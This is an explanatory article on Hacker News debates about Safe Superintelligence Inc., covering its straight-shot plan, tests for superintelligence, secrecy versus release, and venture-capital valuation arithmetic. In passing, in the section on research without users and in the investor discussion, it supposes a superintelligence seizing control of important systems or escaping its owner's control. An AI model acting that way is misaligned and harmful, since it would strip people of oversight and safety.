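# How Hacker News received Safe Superintelligence Inc.

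## The announcement and the two Hacker News threads

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) is an American artificial intelligence company that Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy announced on 19 June 2024. Its only goal was to build a safe superintelligence, and the founders planned to sell nothing until they had done so. Programmers and investors debated the plan that day on Hacker News (HN), a discussion site run by the start-up investor Y Combinator (the "launch thread"). They debated it again on 4 September 2024, when news came out that SSI had raised $1 billion (the "funding thread").

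A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) only has to be able to do or learn roughly any intellectual task that a human can. Neither term has an agreed test. In the funding thread, the commenter lucubratory proposed a fairly practical test for AGI: whether the system could stand in for any remote worker, including learning new duties on the job and designing AI systems. A chess engine that beats every human at chess would still fail this test because it can't make sense of an expense report.

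Many people in that thread use "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably. If AGI is out of reach then so is superintelligence, so doubts about AGI count against SSI as well. But a company could build AGI and still fall well short of what SSI's founders promised.

### The founding statement

Safe Superintelligence launched with a plain web page of a little over 200 words. The founders open by claiming that superintelligence is within reach, then call building a safe one the most important technical problem of the age. They describe a "straight-shot" laboratory with "one goal and one product". They deliberately use SSI to mean both the company and the thing it plans to build, calling it their mission, name and whole product roadmap.

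The founders wrote that they would approach safety and capabilities (what an AI system is able to do) "in tandem", as technical problems that call for engineering and scientific breakthroughs. They would advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that safety stayed ahead. Read literally, this is quite a strong commitment, because the means of keeping a system safe would have to exist before the system is powerful enough to need them. If safety research stalled, the company would have to slow or stop its work on capabilities, though the founders did not say this explicitly.

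They also wrote that their business model would insulate safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressure, and that a single focus would free the staff from management overhead and product cycles. The rest of the announcement was mostly recruitment for a "lean" team of engineers and researchers in Palo Alto, California, and Tel Aviv, where the founders said they had deep roots. SSI had ten employees in September, according to Reuters.

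In an interview with Bloomberg, Sutskever went further than promising a single product and said SSI would release nothing until that product was finished. The Verge's report, *OpenAI’s former chief scientist is starting a new AI company*, quotes him as saying that safe superintelligence would be the first product and that the company "will not do anything else" until then. People call this plan SSI's straight shot. Most AI companies instead sell access to each model they finish and use the income to help pay for the next.

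### What the founders left out

The statement describes SSI's investors as "aligned" with its goal but names none of them. Simon Sharwood, a technology journalist, immediately noticed this and that the page didn't describe the business model either. GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?* also listed the source of the money among the things outsiders didn't know. Funding was an obvious question because, as The Information pointed out, a laboratory without revenue needs substantial outside capital. Sutskever would not discuss his backers or how much they had invested. Gross said, correctly, that raising capital would not be a problem.

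The statement doesn't describe a method either. "Revolutionary engineering and scientific breakthroughs" covers almost anything a research laboratory might do. *AI #69*, that week's issue of an AI newsletter, complained that Sutskever's statements revealed nothing meaningful about how he would make a superintelligence safe. It conceded that a small team with no products was an improvement, but maintained that founding another company to build superintelligence was the worst possible thing to do. A start-up has good commercial reasons to keep its research ideas private, and few laboratories publish a technical plan on their first day, but the lack of detail left outsiders with only the founders' reputations to go on.

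The statement's most important omission for judging SSI is a test of success. The founders didn't explain how they would know that a system was superintelligent or that it was safe. Michael Tsai, a Mac software developer who found the statement through HN, wrote in his blog post *Safe Superintelligence Inc* (2024) that he didn't really understand how they could tell whether what they were doing was safe.

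GZERO Media quotes Sutskever as saying that he meant "safe" as in nuclear safety, as opposed to "trust and safety", the internet industry's term for content moderation and similar work. So he had catastrophe in mind, rather than rude chatbots. But the comparison is limited, because nuclear regulators work with numerical targets, such as how often a reactor core may suffer damage per year of operation, and SSI published nothing comparable.

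The founding statement also leaves unclear whose actions the safety was supposed to cover. Tsai thought people worried more about what humans would do with AI than about what an AI would do by itself, and he doubted that SSI could control the human part. By contrast, a commenter under *Safe Superintelligence Inc* thought safety included preventing human misuse, because a safe superintelligence would understand the consequences of its actions and therefore refuse to tell users how to engineer viruses against people they hated.

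### The founders

Sutskever, the best known of the three, co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and was its chief scientist until he left in May 2024. He was on the board that removed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and Hetzner (2024) calls the episode a failed mutiny.

Gross had been a partner at Y Combinator and had worked on AI at Apple. Accounts differ on how senior he was there. Axios' *Ilya Sutskever's AI startup raises more than $1 billion* (2024) calls him Apple's former AI chief, while Hetzner calls him a "former AI executive". Levy came from OpenAI, where he was an engineer, according to Constellation Research's *Safe Superintelligence Inc. launches* (2024).

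### How Hacker News works

Anyone with an HN account can submit a link, and other users can vote it up. The software ranks stories by dividing their points by a power of their age, so a story has to keep gathering votes to stay on the front page. Most drop off within a day. Users with some standing on the site can flag stories or comments that they think break the rules, and enough flags will push a story down the rankings or hide a comment. Moderators can also intervene manually, and the software lowers the ranking of discussions that look overheated.

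Each story has its own page of comments, with replies nested under the comments they answer. Votes affect which comments appear near the top, but HN shows a comment's score only to the person who wrote it. Most people post under pseudonyms, and the site does not check who they are or what they do for a living.

Y Combinator, which owns HN, puts small sums into large batches of very young companies, and HN's readership grew up around that business. Its readers write software, work at start-ups, have founded one or would like to fund one. Altman ran Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019, before he turned to OpenAI full time, and Gross was once a partner there. Sutskever had tried to remove Altman and was now in business with Gross, so it is hard to say whether any favouritism would have helped or hurt SSI.

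The funding thread shows little sign of favouritism. Many comments are scathing about venture capital (VC) funds, which buy stakes in young companies, a business close to Y Combinator's own. Y Combinator's ownership of Hacker News probably matters more for who visits the site. The commenter gigatexal opens the thread with a question for venture capitalists, assuming they are reading because the site is Y Combinator's.

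### The launch thread and the funding thread

The account nick_pou submitted SSI's statement on 19 June 2024 under the title "Safe Superintelligence Inc." (HN item 40730156). One snapshot of that month's most popular stories shows 579 points and 375 comments. Another shows 583 and 383, so the counts were still rising and the final totals are probably higher.

That made it a big story for the site, though not an exceptional one. In the same set of snapshots, the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a new model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, has 639 points and 271 comments, and OpenAI's partnership with Apple has 418 points and 313 comments. SSI's page got more comments than either, though it offered nothing to download or try. The comparison is rough because the snapshots may have caught the stories at different ages. The US Supreme Court's decision to overturn the "Chevron" doctrine on the powers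 of federal agencies drew still more comments, 1,207.

Tsai linked to the launch thread on 20 June. Searches for the thread's title and for phrases from the statement found no readable copy of the thread and no page that quotes it, though a copy may well exist. The content of the comments is therefore unknown so far, although the figures show that people wrote many of them on launch day.

The funding thread (item 41445413) is about a Reuters story of 4 September 2024 on the $1 billion round. A mirror of the thread preserves about 170 comments, without scores or times, and may be incomplete. Two of the comments appear only as "flagged" and two more only as "deleted". No count of the story's points was found.

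The second thread came eleven weeks after the first. By then, in September, commenters knew that professional investors had looked at SSI and invested, which nobody outside knew in June. They were also replying to a news story about money, whereas the June submission was a mission statement. Their preoccupation with returns therefore doesn't show what concerned commenters in the launch thread, who may have had quite different concerns.

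### Comments as evidence

A thread like this is useful as a record of arguments. Someone argues that SSI could or could not succeed, others object, and sometimes the first person improves the argument in response. Readers can judge the arguments without knowing who made them. Some of the claims are also specific enough to compare with what happened later.

The comments are not a reliable measure of how many people held each view, because the commenters selected themselves and most readers of any HN story never comment. Points don't help much either, since people vote for stories they find interesting or want to see discussed. The 579 points on the launch thread could include many votes from people who thought the plan was silly.

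The account trashtester wrote six of the roughly 170 comments in the mirror and jhylau wrote four, while many others left a single line or a joke. In a small thread, that is enough to make one person's view look widely shared.

Pseudonyms cause more trouble when an argument rests on inside knowledge. Jhylau confidently explained how partners at large VC funds think about their investments. When another user asked whether jhylau was a venture capitalist, jhylau replied at some length without answering the question. A third user, lazzlazzlazz, said the explanation could hardly be less true, but gave no credentials either. Readers can't tell which of them was in a position to know, so settling the dispute requires outside evidence about how such funds earn their money.

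Judging by who answers whom, two comments set the subject for almost three quarters of the thread. About 75 of the comments in the mirror descend from gigatexal's opening question about how investors in AI companies could ever make their money back, and nearly 50 more descend from xianshou's comparison of SSI to the Manhattan Project. People reply to what they see first, so with a different question at the top, the same commenters might have mostly discussed whether a superintelligence can be made safe.

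## Whether a laboratory can aim straight at superintelligence

Commenters in the Hacker News funding thread had two main objections to SSI's plan. Many thought nobody knew how to build a superintelligence, and others asked how SSI would know if it had built one. They barely discussed the further problem that a company with no users has nobody to point out its mistakes.

### The Manhattan Project comparison

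Xianshou observed that SSI had started with as much money as OpenAI but had promised to release nothing before superintelligence, and asked whether this was the closest modern equivalent to the Manhattan Project.

Paxys replied with a list of what SSI lacked, including urgency, well-defined goals, target dates, public ownership and accountability. Digging thought the Manhattan Project had lacked most of these too. They argued that its urgency was fake once Germany clearly had no chance of building a bomb, that the race to AGI was more real, and that the public had no say in a programme that Congress and even Truman knew nothing about. Digging is mostly right about the secrecy. They also said that several scientists left in protest, but historians know of only one, the physicist Joseph Rotblat.

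On whether a superintelligence can be built, Janalsncm argued that physicists already understood how a runaway chain reaction would work when the Manhattan Project began, and that most of the budget went on refining uranium. The history largely supports this. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in 1940, two years before the project started, that a bomb would need only a small amount of uranium-235, and the plants that made uranium and plutonium took most of the money. The project still had surprises. Los Alamos had to abandon its first design for a plutonium bomb in 1944, though its physicists could explain exactly what had gone wrong.

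Janalsncm wrote that researchers don't even know what the sub-problems of AGI are. Janalsncm thought fusion power was a better comparison, but still a generous one, because physicists know how fusion works and have already achieved it in thermonuclear weapons.

Liminvorous objected that nobody had built a nuclear bomb before the Manhattan Project either. That fairly answers anyone who thinks new things are impossible, but janalsncm hadn't said so. Zeroonetwothree pointed out that the same reasoning would support time travel. Yizahi replied more usefully that scientists had calculated that a bomb was feasible before trying to build one, whereas AI researchers are still arguing about what intelligence is.

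Yizahi also saw a "significant possibility" that neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI, could never produce a superintelligence. Davedx answered that human brains use neural networks. Several people called the resemblance superficial, and sva_ added that brains seem to learn very differently. Semiquaver replied, more convincingly, that there is always a significant possibility that something unprecedented will turn out to be infeasible with a particular approach. Yizahi's doubt is reasonable, but it applies to every ambitious research project, so we learn little about SSI from it.

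Aithrowaway1987 complained more specifically that artificial networks can't keep learning over a long period as animals do. SSI reportedly later worked on this problem.

### Scale or a new method

In 2024 much of the industry was betting on larger models trained on more data with more computing power. Fsndz thought it clear that scaling up large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would not produce AGI. When bottlepalm asked for evidence that scaling wouldn't improve AI, janalsncm replied that improvement wasn't the issue, comparing scaling to building a bigger pogo stick, which jumps higher but will never reach the moon.

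To support the pogo stick analogy, janalsncm used chess as an example. There are more chess positions than atoms in the universe, janalsncm argued, so nobody could train a language model on all of them, and life is far less constrained than chess and full of new situations. The commenter added that a phone can already run a superhuman chess program, so a giant general model would be a wasteful way to get one.

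The arithmetic is wrong, because there are fewer legal chess positions than atoms in the observable universe, although there are more possible games. More importantly, a program doesn't need to see every position. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess after playing tens of millions of games against itself, which covered only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. It learned patterns that also applied to positions it hadn't seen. Janalsncm should have asked how well a model performs on unfamiliar inputs, which researchers call generalisation.

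Sutskever made this better argument himself in November 2025, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, but will probably have a worse career than a student who does nearly as well after 100 hours. He did not believe that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and he expected the industry's current approach to "go some distance and then peter out". He also said that "we don't know how to build" the system he wanted.

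So the head of SSI agreed with the sceptics about the state of knowledge but disagreed about what to do next. In the funding thread, throwawayk7h had complained that everyone assumed SSI wanted to build a very large language model, and guessed that a company with roughly ten years to work might instead be hoping for one or two inventions as important as the transformer, the 2017 network design that made modern language models possible. Slashdave denied that everyone made that assumption. Throwawayk7h's guess fits the interview well, since Sutskever described SSI as an "age of research" company with some promising ideas about generalisation to investigate, though he would not say what they were.

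For janalsncm's reasons, this makes the Manhattan Project a poor model for SSI, but it also makes SSI's plan more sensible. Founding a laboratory to look for a missing idea is normal. SSI's announcement was odd because the company promised a superintelligence as though the remaining work were mostly engineering. When Patel asked how long it would take to build a system that learns as well as a human, Sutskever said 5 to 20 years.

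His forecast that everyone else's progress would peter out looks worse, as there was little sign of that a year later. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, described AI capabilities as "advancing scary fast" and thought that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year. The progress can't be credited to scale alone, because laboratories have also changed how they train models. Sutskever himself noted that they had moved on to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its scores.

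### Recognising a superintelligence

After reading the news story, Apwell23 couldn't see how SSI would know that it had reached superintelligence, and asked whether this was a case of the emperor having no clothes. Crappybird expected the company to dilute the term. When the pressure to release something became too great, SSI could just label its latest language model "Superintelligence™".

The Manhattan Project's success was easy to recognise. "We wanted a big bomb," alexilliamson wrote, and anyone watching the desert test in July 1945 could tell that it had worked. When Mistletoe asked how people would recognise an intelligence greater than their own, khafra joked that it would propose a test that satisfied nearly everyone. Munksbeer thought it would be able to answer Mistletoe's question to Mistletoe's satisfaction. The serious difficulty is that a system that argues very well could convince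 people it was more intelligent than they are even if it wasn't.

Other commenters offered tests that don't depend on how persuasive the machine is. Superaffective would define AGI by whether an AI can do a job that normally pays a salary. Lucubratory's remote-worker test is a stricter version. Either test would make crappybird's trick harder, because an employer would soon find out whether a product branded as superintelligence could do the accounts.

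But both are tests for AGI, so SSI would need a harder one, and nobody in the thread proposed one. Even these tests leave details unsettled, such as how many mistakes the worker may make and how much supervision it may need. No AI had clearly passed by November 2026, when Mowshowitz still listed "AIs capable of all remote work" among things that might come within a year. SSI would also have trouble running the tests, because the obvious way is to let employers use the system, and the company had promised not to do that until it had already succeeded.

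In 2025 Sutskever described a goal that was more concrete than the founding statement's and easier to meet. He told Patel that the term AGI set too high a standard, one that humans don't meet because they lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning as they go. He imagined SSI producing "a superintelligent 15-year-old" that knows little but is eager to learn, and sending it off to become a programmer or a doctor. When Patel asked, he confirmed that he meant a mind that can learn every job, not one that can already do them all.

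That suggests a decent test, which is to give the system and a capable person the same unfamiliar job and see who learns it faster. But Sutskever didn't say how much faster the system would have to be, and one that still has to learn, like a 15-year-old, could be released much earlier than one that is already an expert. Later in the interview he suggested that a superintelligence could also be useful while narrow, with different companies' systems excelling in different fields. If narrow systems count, chess programs qualified decades ago. Crappybird's prediction hasn't come true, but SSI could now fulfill it more easily without anyone being able to prove that it cheated.

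### Research without users

Torginus's "non-cynical take" was that Sutskever wanted to do research without having to release a marketable product or work out how to make money from it. Torginus also had a "very cynical take", in which SSI was an extreme version of the social media companies that spent billions on growth and left the business model for later. Layer8 thought the cynical take was obvious. Both could be true, since researchers can enjoy working without customers whether or not the company has a plan to fund the work.

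In the interview, Sutskever defended the arrangement much as torginus had. He said companies in the market have to join a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs on them, while SSI could ignore it and come out when it was ready. SSI had raised $3 billion by then, far less than its rivals, but he argued that the gap in resources for research was smaller than the gap in funding, because the rivals use much of their computing power to run finished models for customers and much of their staff's time on product features.

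Patel objected that, by public estimates, companies like OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever replied that it depended on how they used the money, since large laboratories split their resources among many projects. He pointed out that researchers built AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, on two graphics processors, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. These examples are good evidence that important ideas can be developed with little computing power at first. But Sutskever also agreed with Patel that the transformer convinced people only as it was shown to work at larger and larger scales, so SSI would eventually need a big computer too. By July 2026 it had arranged access to one, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence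 gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

Staying out of the market may also help people outside SSI. Each impressive new model pushes rival laboratories to rush out their own, and a company that releases nothing adds less to that pressure. It can also concentrate on the safety problems of superintelligence instead of policing what a chatbot tells customers. But rivals who can't see SSI's work may imagine that it is ahead of them and rush anyway.

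Patel argued against working in private. He couldn't think of another engineering discipline in which people made the product safer mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. Flying is much safer than it was decades ago, and bugs in Linux are much harder to find, mostly because people used these systems, noticed failures and corrected them. He asked why superintelligence would be different.

One answer is that some failures don't allow a second attempt. An air crash kills the people on board, but investigators can use what they learn to make other aircraft safer. A superintelligence that seized control of important systems might leave nobody able to investigate. Manufacturers also test aircraft extensively before they carry passengers. But these points support careful testing, not secrecy. A laboratory can learn from the failures of weaker systems while those failures still do little harm,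 and SSI's original plan gave up most of that information.

Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would involve gradual release. He said the only question was what to release first, and that the AI he compared to a 15-year-old would learn by trial and error in the world. This concedes a good deal to Patel, but SSI still wouldn't learn from users until it had built something it considers superintelligent, when mistakes would be most serious.

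The record of the companies that do sell products also fits poorly with torginus's charitable reading. In the funding thread, andy_ppp said they had never seen AI invent anything and bet that the space of possibilities was too large for an algorithm to search. That remark is now outdated, as Anthropic has identified a new theoretical method for solving mathematical problems that encryption relies on, according to The News International's *Sam Altman raises critical question about superintelligence amid Anthropic breakthrough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, treated that week's advances in cryptography as a warning that AI "will crack things" in ways people hadn't considered. The US government and eight large technology companies were urging a rapid move to new forms of encryption.

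Anthropic, OpenAI and Google evidently still do original research while serving paying customers. SSI may still find something the others missed because they were busy with products, but it published no research in its first two years, so outsiders have no results to compare with theirs.

### The straight shot after 2024

On his blog, the software engineer Alec Muffett quoted Sutskever's launch-day promise of a straight shot at superintelligence, taking it from *OpenAI's former chief scientist is starting a new AI company*. He didn't believe the plan would "ship in the stated form". He expected successful AI safety start-ups to end up built into other technologies, and compared them to the people who made money in gold rushes by selling shovels.

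In November 2025 Patel asked Sutskever whether SSI still planned a straight shot, and he answered "Maybe." He still saw merit in avoiding day-to-day competition, but said the company might change course because superintelligence might take a long time and because there was a lot of value in having the most powerful AI out in the world where people could see it. He said that reading an essay about what AI will do is interesting but does not compare with watching an AI do it.

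Sutskever was fairly open about having come, over the previous year, to place more importance on releasing AI incrementally and in advance, and he acknowledged that this might affect SSI's plans. Patel wanted users to find the faults, while Sutskever mainly wanted the public, governments and other AI companies to understand how powerful these systems would become, so that they would take safety more seriously. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a commentary from the day the interview came out, described SSI as a company "about which little else is known" beyond its funding.

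In August 2026, SSI seemed about to release a product. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said on a podcast early that month that the company planned to release its first model in August. Then Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, which has also backed SSI, said that he had access to a new model, which he didn't name, and that its release would be the most important of the year. *Ilya新模型要来了* (机器之心, 2026) linked the two statements and also passed on a rumour that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends.

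Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) explained what such a breakthrough might involve. Training fixes a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its answers. After that, the model can use a document during a conversation but learns nothing permanent from it. SSI's model could apparently update its weights as it read. This would fit Sutskever's comparison to a 15-year-old and answer aithrowaway1987's complaint about networks that can't keep learning. But the evidence was thin. It came from investors with a stake in the company, rumours and unnamed experts, while Sutskever kept quiet. The Israeli newspaper Globes also thought it far from certain that SSI had made a safer model.

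A news search running to early December 2026 found no report of a release in August or since. When Mowshowitz reviewed the latest models on 19 November, he named models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but none from SSI. The company may well have shown something privately to friends and investors, as some of the experts in Globes believed, but the public has had nothing to try.

SSI has therefore kept its promise so far, though perhaps only because the model was late. Sutskever's reasons for breaking it have probably weakened since 2025. Other companies' systems already show the public what powerful AI can do, and progress is so fast that a long wait looks less likely. Pressure to break it may instead come from investors. Globes reported estimates that some of them were pushing Sutskever to show progress towards a product.

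## Why investors would fund a company with no product

Gigatexal, who opened the Hacker News funding thread, could think of only one business plan for an AI company, which was to have the best model and sell subscriptions to it. They doubted this would be profitable, since OpenAI already seemed to take much of the industry's revenue and free open-source models kept improving. SSI didn't plan to try even this. On launch day, Transformer's *Ilya Sutskever is betting on very cheap superintelligence* had described Sutskever's business plan, "or lack thereof", as more intriguing than his goal.

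In September 2024 SSI's executives told Reuters that they had raised $1 billion in cash. The deal reportedly valued the whole company at $5 billion, though SSI didn't confirm this. If that figure includes the new money, the investors bought a fifth of a company with ten employees. The investors were the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Sequoia Capital, DST Global and SV Angel, plus NFDG, a partnership that Gross ran with the investor Nat Friedman, which put Gross on both sides of the deal.

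The funds said little about why they invested. Sequoia Capital's web page about the investment, *Safe Superintelligence*, dates the partnership to 2024 and otherwise repeats SSI's slogan. Commenters on Hacker News did offer reasons.

Some commenters were surprised that the investment was in cash. Htrp wrote that AI start-ups usually get part of their funding as credits for cloud computing, and TezNoble1988 suspected that SSI would receive the $1 billion in instalments as it met milestones. If SSI did get it all at once, it could have bought short-term government bills, as laluser suggested, and earned about $50 million a year at the interest rates of the time, enough to support a staff of ten.

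### One enormous win

Reissbaker gave gigatexal the standard explanation of venture capital. Most of the companies in a fund fail, so the fund needs a few investments that return many times their cost. If a fund puts equal amounts into 30 companies, loses everything on 29 and gets back a hundred times its investment in the last, its money still more than triples. By this reasoning, an investor can fund SSI without believing that it will probably succeed, and reissbaker thought it would most likely fail.

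According to reissbaker, an investor needs strong belief in the team and a story about how the company could become enormous. Sutskever's record was the reason to believe in the team. The story was that the first AI more intelligent than people could improve itself faster and more cheaply than outsiders could improve theirs, so whoever built it would keep pulling ahead.

Reissbaker estimated that if an AI as good as a human expert ran on 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips, its owner could add a research team that worked around the clock for less than $2 million. At roughly $30,000 a chip, the hardware does cost about that much. But reissbaker assumed a speed of five tokens (word fragments) per second, which is closer to the output of one person talking fast than to that of a team.

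The lead also depends on how intelligent machines can become. Reissbaker admitted that if they could become only slightly smarter than Einstein, self-improvement would soon stop, open-source models would catch up and SSI's profit margins would disappear. Reissbaker also expected SSI's focus on safety to slow it down.

Two commenters also questioned whether the winner would benefit. Trashtester thought that a superintelligence under one owner's control might be worth more than every asset on earth, but doubted that it would stay under control for long. Sadtoot imagined the winner with "a big number in their bank account" while the machine took their body apart to make solar panels. Investors share everyone else's interest in preventing that outcome, because their SSI shares would be worth nothing to them if they were dead.

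Reissbaker's account explains why a fund would consider SSI at all. Friedman, in *Does Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence company make any sense?*, similarly concludes that the company makes almost no sense as a normal start-up with a product roadmap. But investors can justify any price with a good enough story. Manquer compared the round to Sequoia's investment in FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Sequoia lost about $214 million on FTX, and told its investors that the fund with most of that loss had about $7.5 billion of gains elsewhere. Gains like these can help a fund survive an awful investment, but they don't make the investment any better.

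### Fees and paper gains

Jhylau thought that the largest venture capital funds hardly needed SSI to succeed. These funds manage money for limited partners (LPs), such as pension funds and university endowments, and charge a yearly fee of about 2%. A $5 billion fund therefore collects about $100 million a year, however its companies perform. To keep collecting fees, the firm has to raise another fund every two or three years. Jhylau argued that it does so by investing in exciting ideas and then pointing to "paper markups", increases in the value of its stakes when a company sells new shares at a higher price. In Jhylau's view, Sutskever could certainly raise more money at a higher valuation, so SSI was a safe source of markups even if it later failed.

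When another user objected, jhylau conceded that the funds do want to find winners, but said there aren't many, and that a fund with billions to spend has to put some of the money into marginal ideas.

Lazzlazzlazz replied that large funds care almost entirely about DPI (distributions to paid-in capital), the cash a fund has paid back to its investors divided by the cash they put in. Lazzlazzlazz said managers make much more from real returns than from fees, which mostly go toward running the firm, and that only real returns can guarantee the next fund.

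Fund managers typically keep 20% of a fund's profit, on top of the fee. Over ten years, the fees on a $5 billion fund come to at most $1 billion, and the managers' share of the profit reaches that amount only if the fund doubles its money. So lazzlazzlazz is right about excellent funds and jhylau about mediocre ones. Managers collect fees for years before they know which kind they are running.

Baxtr doubted that anyone could raise more than one fund jhylau's way. Conradev answered that a firm could raise and invest two or three before the first showed any returns. The timing supports this, since a firm that starts a fund every three years is on its third by year six, while a company like SSI might take ten or fifteen years to pay out. But LPs see how a fund's other companies are doing before then, so a firm whose exciting investments had all failed would probably struggle to raise another.

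Jhylau replied to the point about track records by saying that LPs judge funds mostly by IRR, the internal rate of return. IRR is the yearly growth rate that would turn the money invested into the money paid out plus the estimated value of whatever the fund still holds, so paper gains count towards it. Jhylau described the people who choose funds for pension schemes as salaried employees whose bonuses depend on IRR and who will have changed jobs before any cash comes back. Neom, who invests in funds as an LP, thought this was too harsh. The pension funds neom had looked at kept only a tiny part of their money in venture capital, and their staff were happy to let the venture funds take risks.

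SSI's valuation soon rose. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was raising more than $1 billion at a valuation above $30 billion, with $500 million coming from Greenoaks Capital Partners. SSI still had no revenue. According to 机器之心, the company ultimately raised $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation. That April, Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported that Google's parent company and the chipmaker Nvidia had also invested.

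A fund that paid $100 million for 2% of SSI in September 2024 would have owned 1.875% after the 2025 round, which sold a sixteenth of the company if the $32 billion valuation included the new money. That stake would have been worth $600 million, six times what the fund had paid about seven months earlier. The fund's IRR (annualized return) on the investment would have looked very high, but its DPI (cash returned to the fund's investors, divided by what they put in) would have been zero because the gain was all on paper.

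Jhylau's forecast soon proved correct, but that doesn't show that jhylau was right about investors' motives, because a fund that sincerely expected SSI to succeed would have reported the same gain. Greenoaks may have paid the higher price because it saw promising research or because other investors were eager to buy, and SSI has published nothing that would help outsiders tell which.

### One chance in 400

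Throwawayk7h used SSI's $5 billion valuation to estimate how likely investors thought it was to succeed. The commenter reasoned that a superintelligence that cured every disease should be worth at least $2 trillion, so investors must have given SSI at most a 1 in 400 chance. Tasuki likewise said the valuation would have been a lot higher if anyone were sure.

This is a good way to think about the price, but throwawayk7h treated $2 trillion in the future as if it were $2 trillion today, despite mentioning a wait of a decade or so. An investor who wants a 20% annual return needs each dollar to become $6.19 after ten years, so $2 trillion then is worth about $323 billion now. Dividing $5 billion by that gives a chance of 1 in 65.

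A fuller version of the calculation is p = (V − R) × (1 + r)^T ÷ W, where p is the chance of success, V is the valuation, W is the prize, T is the wait in years and r is the yearly return investors want. R is today's value of whatever the shares might fetch if the company doesn't win the prize, such as from a sale to a buyer who wants its researchers.

Including R, the value of the lesser outcomes, lowers the implied chance. If investors valued those outcomes at $1 billion, the remaining $4 billion implies a chance of 1 in 81. Funds also usually have the right to get their money back before the founders receive anything, which reduces their losses in a modest sale.

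The estimate also omits factors that would raise the required chance of success. SSI would have to sell more shares to pay for computers, and if those sales halved the first investors' stake, the required chance would rise from 1 in 65 to 1 in 32, ignoring R. Slashdave objected that no amount of intelligence can cure diseases without experimental data. If trials added five years to the wait, that delay alone would raise the required chance from 1 in 65 to 1 in 26.

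The prize is the weakest number. Trashtester pointed out that a company renting out artificial workers would leave most of the profit to its customers, so curing every disease might be worth far more to patients than to SSI. On the other hand, $2 trillion now looks fairly small for a superintelligence. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, puts a company that sells chatbots and coding tools at more than half of throwawayk7h's prize. The implied chances change a lot with a prize of $10 trillion and with SSI's 2025 valuation:

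| SSI's valuation | $2 trillion, ignoring the wait | $2 trillion after ten years | $10 trillion after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion (2024) | 1 in 400 | 1 in 65 | 1 in 323 |
| $32 billion (2025) | 1 in 63 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50 |

*The last two columns assume that investors want 20% a year. All the figures leave out resale value and later share sales.*

At $32 billion, an investor who expected the smaller prize in ten years had to believe that SSI had about a 10% chance of getting it, which is high for a laboratory competing with several richer ones. An investor who expected the larger prize only had to believe in a 2% chance, so two investors could pay the same price even if one thought SSI was five times as likely to succeed as the other did.

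The $5 billion price also doesn't show what investors in general thought of SSI. It was set by people who liked the idea enough to invest, because anyone who found the company hopeless didn't buy and had no practical way to bet against a private company's shares. Bluecalm, who would have loved to invest at that price, guessed that Sutskever could have raised more but preferred a small group of investors who were easy to get along with.

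### Meta's offer

Several commenters expected the investors to make their money by selling the company to a bigger technology company. SteveBK123 summed up the industry's plan as selling to Apple, Google or Microsoft and letting the buyer figure it out. Kimbler claimed that venture capitalists use their seats on the boards of large corporations to arrange such sales while they are still investing.

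Meta, the owner of Facebook, did try to buy SSI. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that the offer came while SSI was raising money at the $32 billion valuation, and that he said no but his co-founder, Gross, in some sense said yes. Gross, who was SSI's chief executive, left in mid-2025 for Meta's new Superintelligence Labs, according to SiliconANGLE, and Sutskever took over his job.

Meta's offer is decent evidence that SSI had a resale value before it had a product. Meta's price is not public, but a sale for $32 billion in cash would have given the 2024 investors roughly six times their money in less than a year, even though SSI had not built superintelligence. They didn't get that return because the founder they had backed wanted to finish building it.

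Gross's departure shows why this kind of resale value is fragile. Most of what Meta could have bought in 2025 was a few dozen people and their ideas, and people can leave. If a company hires a founder directly, it owes the other shareholders nothing for their shares. Sutskever said that Gross was the only person at SSI to join Meta, so the damage was limited. But reissbaker's second condition for investing was belief in the team, and a third of the founding team left within about a year.

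### Chips and the Nvidia deal

Huevosabio predicted that 80% of the first billion would go to Nvidia and a data centre company within six months. Choppaface also expected most of it to go on chips and running costs, and thought that the venture capitalists were partly paying themselves. Choppaface linked to an article about a16z stockpiling AI chips, which the firm offered to start-ups it invested in. If SSI rented those chips, some of a16z's investment would return to a16z as rent, but there is no sign that SSI did so.

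SSI doesn't publish accounts, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Huevosabio seems to have been wrong about the supplier at first, since Friedman's summary of the company includes a deal for TPUs, Google's AI chips. Choppaface's loop still appeared, but with different companies. Google's parent invested in SSI, and SSI paid Google for computing.

On 27 July 2026, SSI and Nvidia announced a long-term partnership. Nvidia called its investment "substantial" but gave no amount (NVIDIA, 2026). Under the published terms, SSI would get access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems, its computing power would grow tenfold, and the companies would work together on Nvidia's current and future platforms. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) quotes a post in which SSI promised the increase within 12 months.

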